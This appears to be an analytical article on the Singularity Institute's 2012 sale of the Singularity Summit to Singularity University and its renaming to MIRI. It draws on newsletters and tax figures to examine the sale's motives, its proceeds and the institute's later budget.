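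The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI said researchers had told it during market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. They also said an organization's name should be very general because its activities can change. The institute cited the Santa Fe Institute and Stanford's AI laboratory as examples. It planned to move its website to intelligence.org by early March, after failing to get miri.org.

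As part of the sale, the institute had to give up its name. This was probably a small loss, because the institute wanted to hire mathematicians and computer scientists, and a plainer name was likely to help.

### Why the institute sold

Muehlhauser called the sale part of the biggest shift in the institute's operations since 2006. In the December 2012 newsletter, he wrote that the Singularity Institute had spent 12 years mainly on building a movement, through the summit, the web community Less Wrong and other programs. He said it had needed supporters and a pool of possible researchers, and now had enough of both to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that qualified people were available if the institute could afford to hire them.

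This is a good argument for spending new money on research, but it does not fully explain why the institute would give up a conference that roughly paid for itself. The other reason was probably staff time. A month before the sale, in MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser thanked "dozens of staff members, contractors, and volunteers" and called the summit "a tremendous amount of work each year". Selling it would free some of that time as well as bring in money.

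The decision reversed the August 2011 strategic plan, which had projected that the summit would grow. Muehlhauser took over three months after that plan, and Timelines dates both the name change and the shift to research to his tenure. In his review of his first year, he was proud that MIRI had produced more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, although some of them were delayed until 2013.

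Muehlhauser supported the sale and spoke for the institute about it, but he did not say who had proposed it or negotiated the terms. The board would normally have to approve a change this large. Kurzweil was still on the board in 2011, and if he remained a director in December 2012, he had a conflict of interest. He may have left by then or taken no part in the decision.

### Why Singularity University bought it

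Singularity University planned to expand the summit and organize it around the eight tracks it taught, which ranged from energy and medicine to entrepreneurship and design. AI, the institute's main subject, would share one track with robotics. Rob Nail, the university's chief executive, said the summit would enrich the university's educational content and expand its "global network".

The university also had a commercial reason to want the summit's audience. It earned $2.9 million from courses in 2011, according to its tax return, which is republished on the website Siviq. Half of that, $1,463,640, came from four- or seven-day programs for executives, which cost $759,053 to run. The summit attracted 800 entrepreneurs, scientists and investors each year, so it was a good place to find more customers.

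The summit was the university's second purchase in a month. On 14 November, Singularity University (2012) had announced that it was buying Singularity Hub, a news website about technology. With the summit and the institute's brand, the university controlled most of the well-known organizations and events with "Singularity" in their names.

The buyer and the seller already had close ties. The 2011 return lists Kurzweil as a trustee and Susan Fonseca-Klein, who had helped run the 2008 summit, as an employee paid $107,733. Thiel also had ties to both organizations. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, he contributed to Singularity University through his foundation, though it is unclear whether he did so before the sale. These connections may be why the institute sold to this buyer, and there is no sign that it looked for another.

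### What the sale brought in

Neither the press release nor the institute's newsletters give a price. The best clue is ProPublica's summary of the institute's tax data, which shows $332,324 from "sales of assets" in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after nothing in 2010 or 2011. The summary does not identify the assets. The full returns and the accountants' reviews for 2012 and 2013, which MIRI lists on its finances page, are most likely to identify them.

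These figures seem to be gains, not sale prices, because the 2014 figure is −$129,329 and a sale price cannot be negative. The difference can be large for shares, since an investor who buys for $100,000 and sells for $110,000 gains only $10,000. It would probably be small for the summit, because the institute had built the conference itself and is unlikely to have given it much value in its accounts.

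The summit probably accounts for most of the 2012 figure. The institute began that year with total assets of $439,304 and had earned $11 in investment income the year before, so it had little else it could have sold at a gain of $332,324. Until 2014 the institute used cash accounting, recording income when the money arrived, so Singularity University would have had to pay by 31 December. The university could probably afford to, since it had about $1.4 million in cash and savings at the end of 2011.

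The 2013 figure is harder to interpret. It could be a second payment for the summit, but the institute had also started to invest, and profits on investments could explain some or all of the $365,806. Its investment income rose from $481 in 2012 to $22,876 in 2013, and it ended the year with $512,105 in securities. Payments for the summit could also have continued after 2013, as the institute was owed $307,971 at the end of 2014. Adding the two years' figures would therefore not give a reliable price.

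The institute reported a surplus of $319,847 in 2012. Without the asset sales, it would have lost $12,477, or about 1% of its spending, so the sale did not rescue it from a crisis. Its other income had almost kept up with its spending, even though spending had risen by more than a third in a year.

The institute planned to put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" of researchers who would work on making advanced AI safe. The accounts fit this plan. The 2012 surplus was almost as large as the income from asset sales, so the institute evidently used little of the money for that year's bills.

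The separate fund also helped with fundraising. On the day of the sale, the institute launched a drive in which eight donors, including Rob Zahra, a major donor in 2007, would match gifts up to $115,000. MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) said that most of the proceeds from the sale would not support daily operations. People might otherwise have assumed that the institute did not need their money after selling its conference.

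The promise was probably not legally binding. The 2014 return classifies all of the institute's net assets at the start of that year as unrestricted, which suggests that the institute had set the money aside voluntarily and could have changed its mind.

### The budget after the sale

The institute took in slightly more in 2013 than in 2012 and spent about half as much.

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
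| Contributions | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 | $1,237,556 |
| Program service revenue | $295,086 | $1,203 | $6,794 |
| Sales of assets | $332,324 | $365,806 | −$129,329 |
| Total revenue | $1,633,946 | $1,722,383 | $1,127,845 |
| Spending | $1,314,099 | $702,093 | $947,787 |
| Surplus | $319,847 | $1,020,290 | $180,058 |
| Net assets at year end | $752,290 | $1,778,189 | $2,186,119 |

Spending fell by $612,006 in 2013, and the end of the summit explains only part of that. If the 2012 summit roughly broke even, it cost at most about $295,000 (all of that year's program service revenue), or just under half of the fall. The share could be higher if the summit lost money, or lower if some of the revenue came from other programs.

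Rationality training probably explains some of the rest, since it had moved to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The institute still listed CFAR's launch and five workshops among its own 2012 accomplishments, so it may have paid for some of them. Contributions to CFAR rose from $70,493 in 2012 to $346,064 in 2013, as it began to raise its own money.

Pay accounts for about a fifth of the fall. Executive pay barely changed, but other salaries and wages dropped from $188,729 to $80,257. The remaining $485,000 or so was mostly for things other than pay. Venues, catering, travel and outside contractors are the obvious candidates, though workshops need these too.

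The institute also came to depend almost entirely on gifts. Excluding asset sales, contributions rose from 77% of its income in 2012 to 98% in 2013. In *Greetings from the Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2013) wrote that July that MIRI was "entirely supported by private funders like you", which was nearly true. Losing ticket income did little short-term harm because contributions grew by $323,364, more than program service revenue fell. Even without asset sales, the institute would have had a surplus of about $654,000 in 2013.

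MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) dates the new focus on research to early 2013. But the institute spent only 41% of its income in 2013, and it ended the year with enough net assets to cover two and a half years of spending at the same rate. Its staff grew mainly in 2014, when it hired two full-time research fellows and its spending on salaries other than executive pay rose to $253,532. It is unclear how much of this spending came from the Friendly AI fund.
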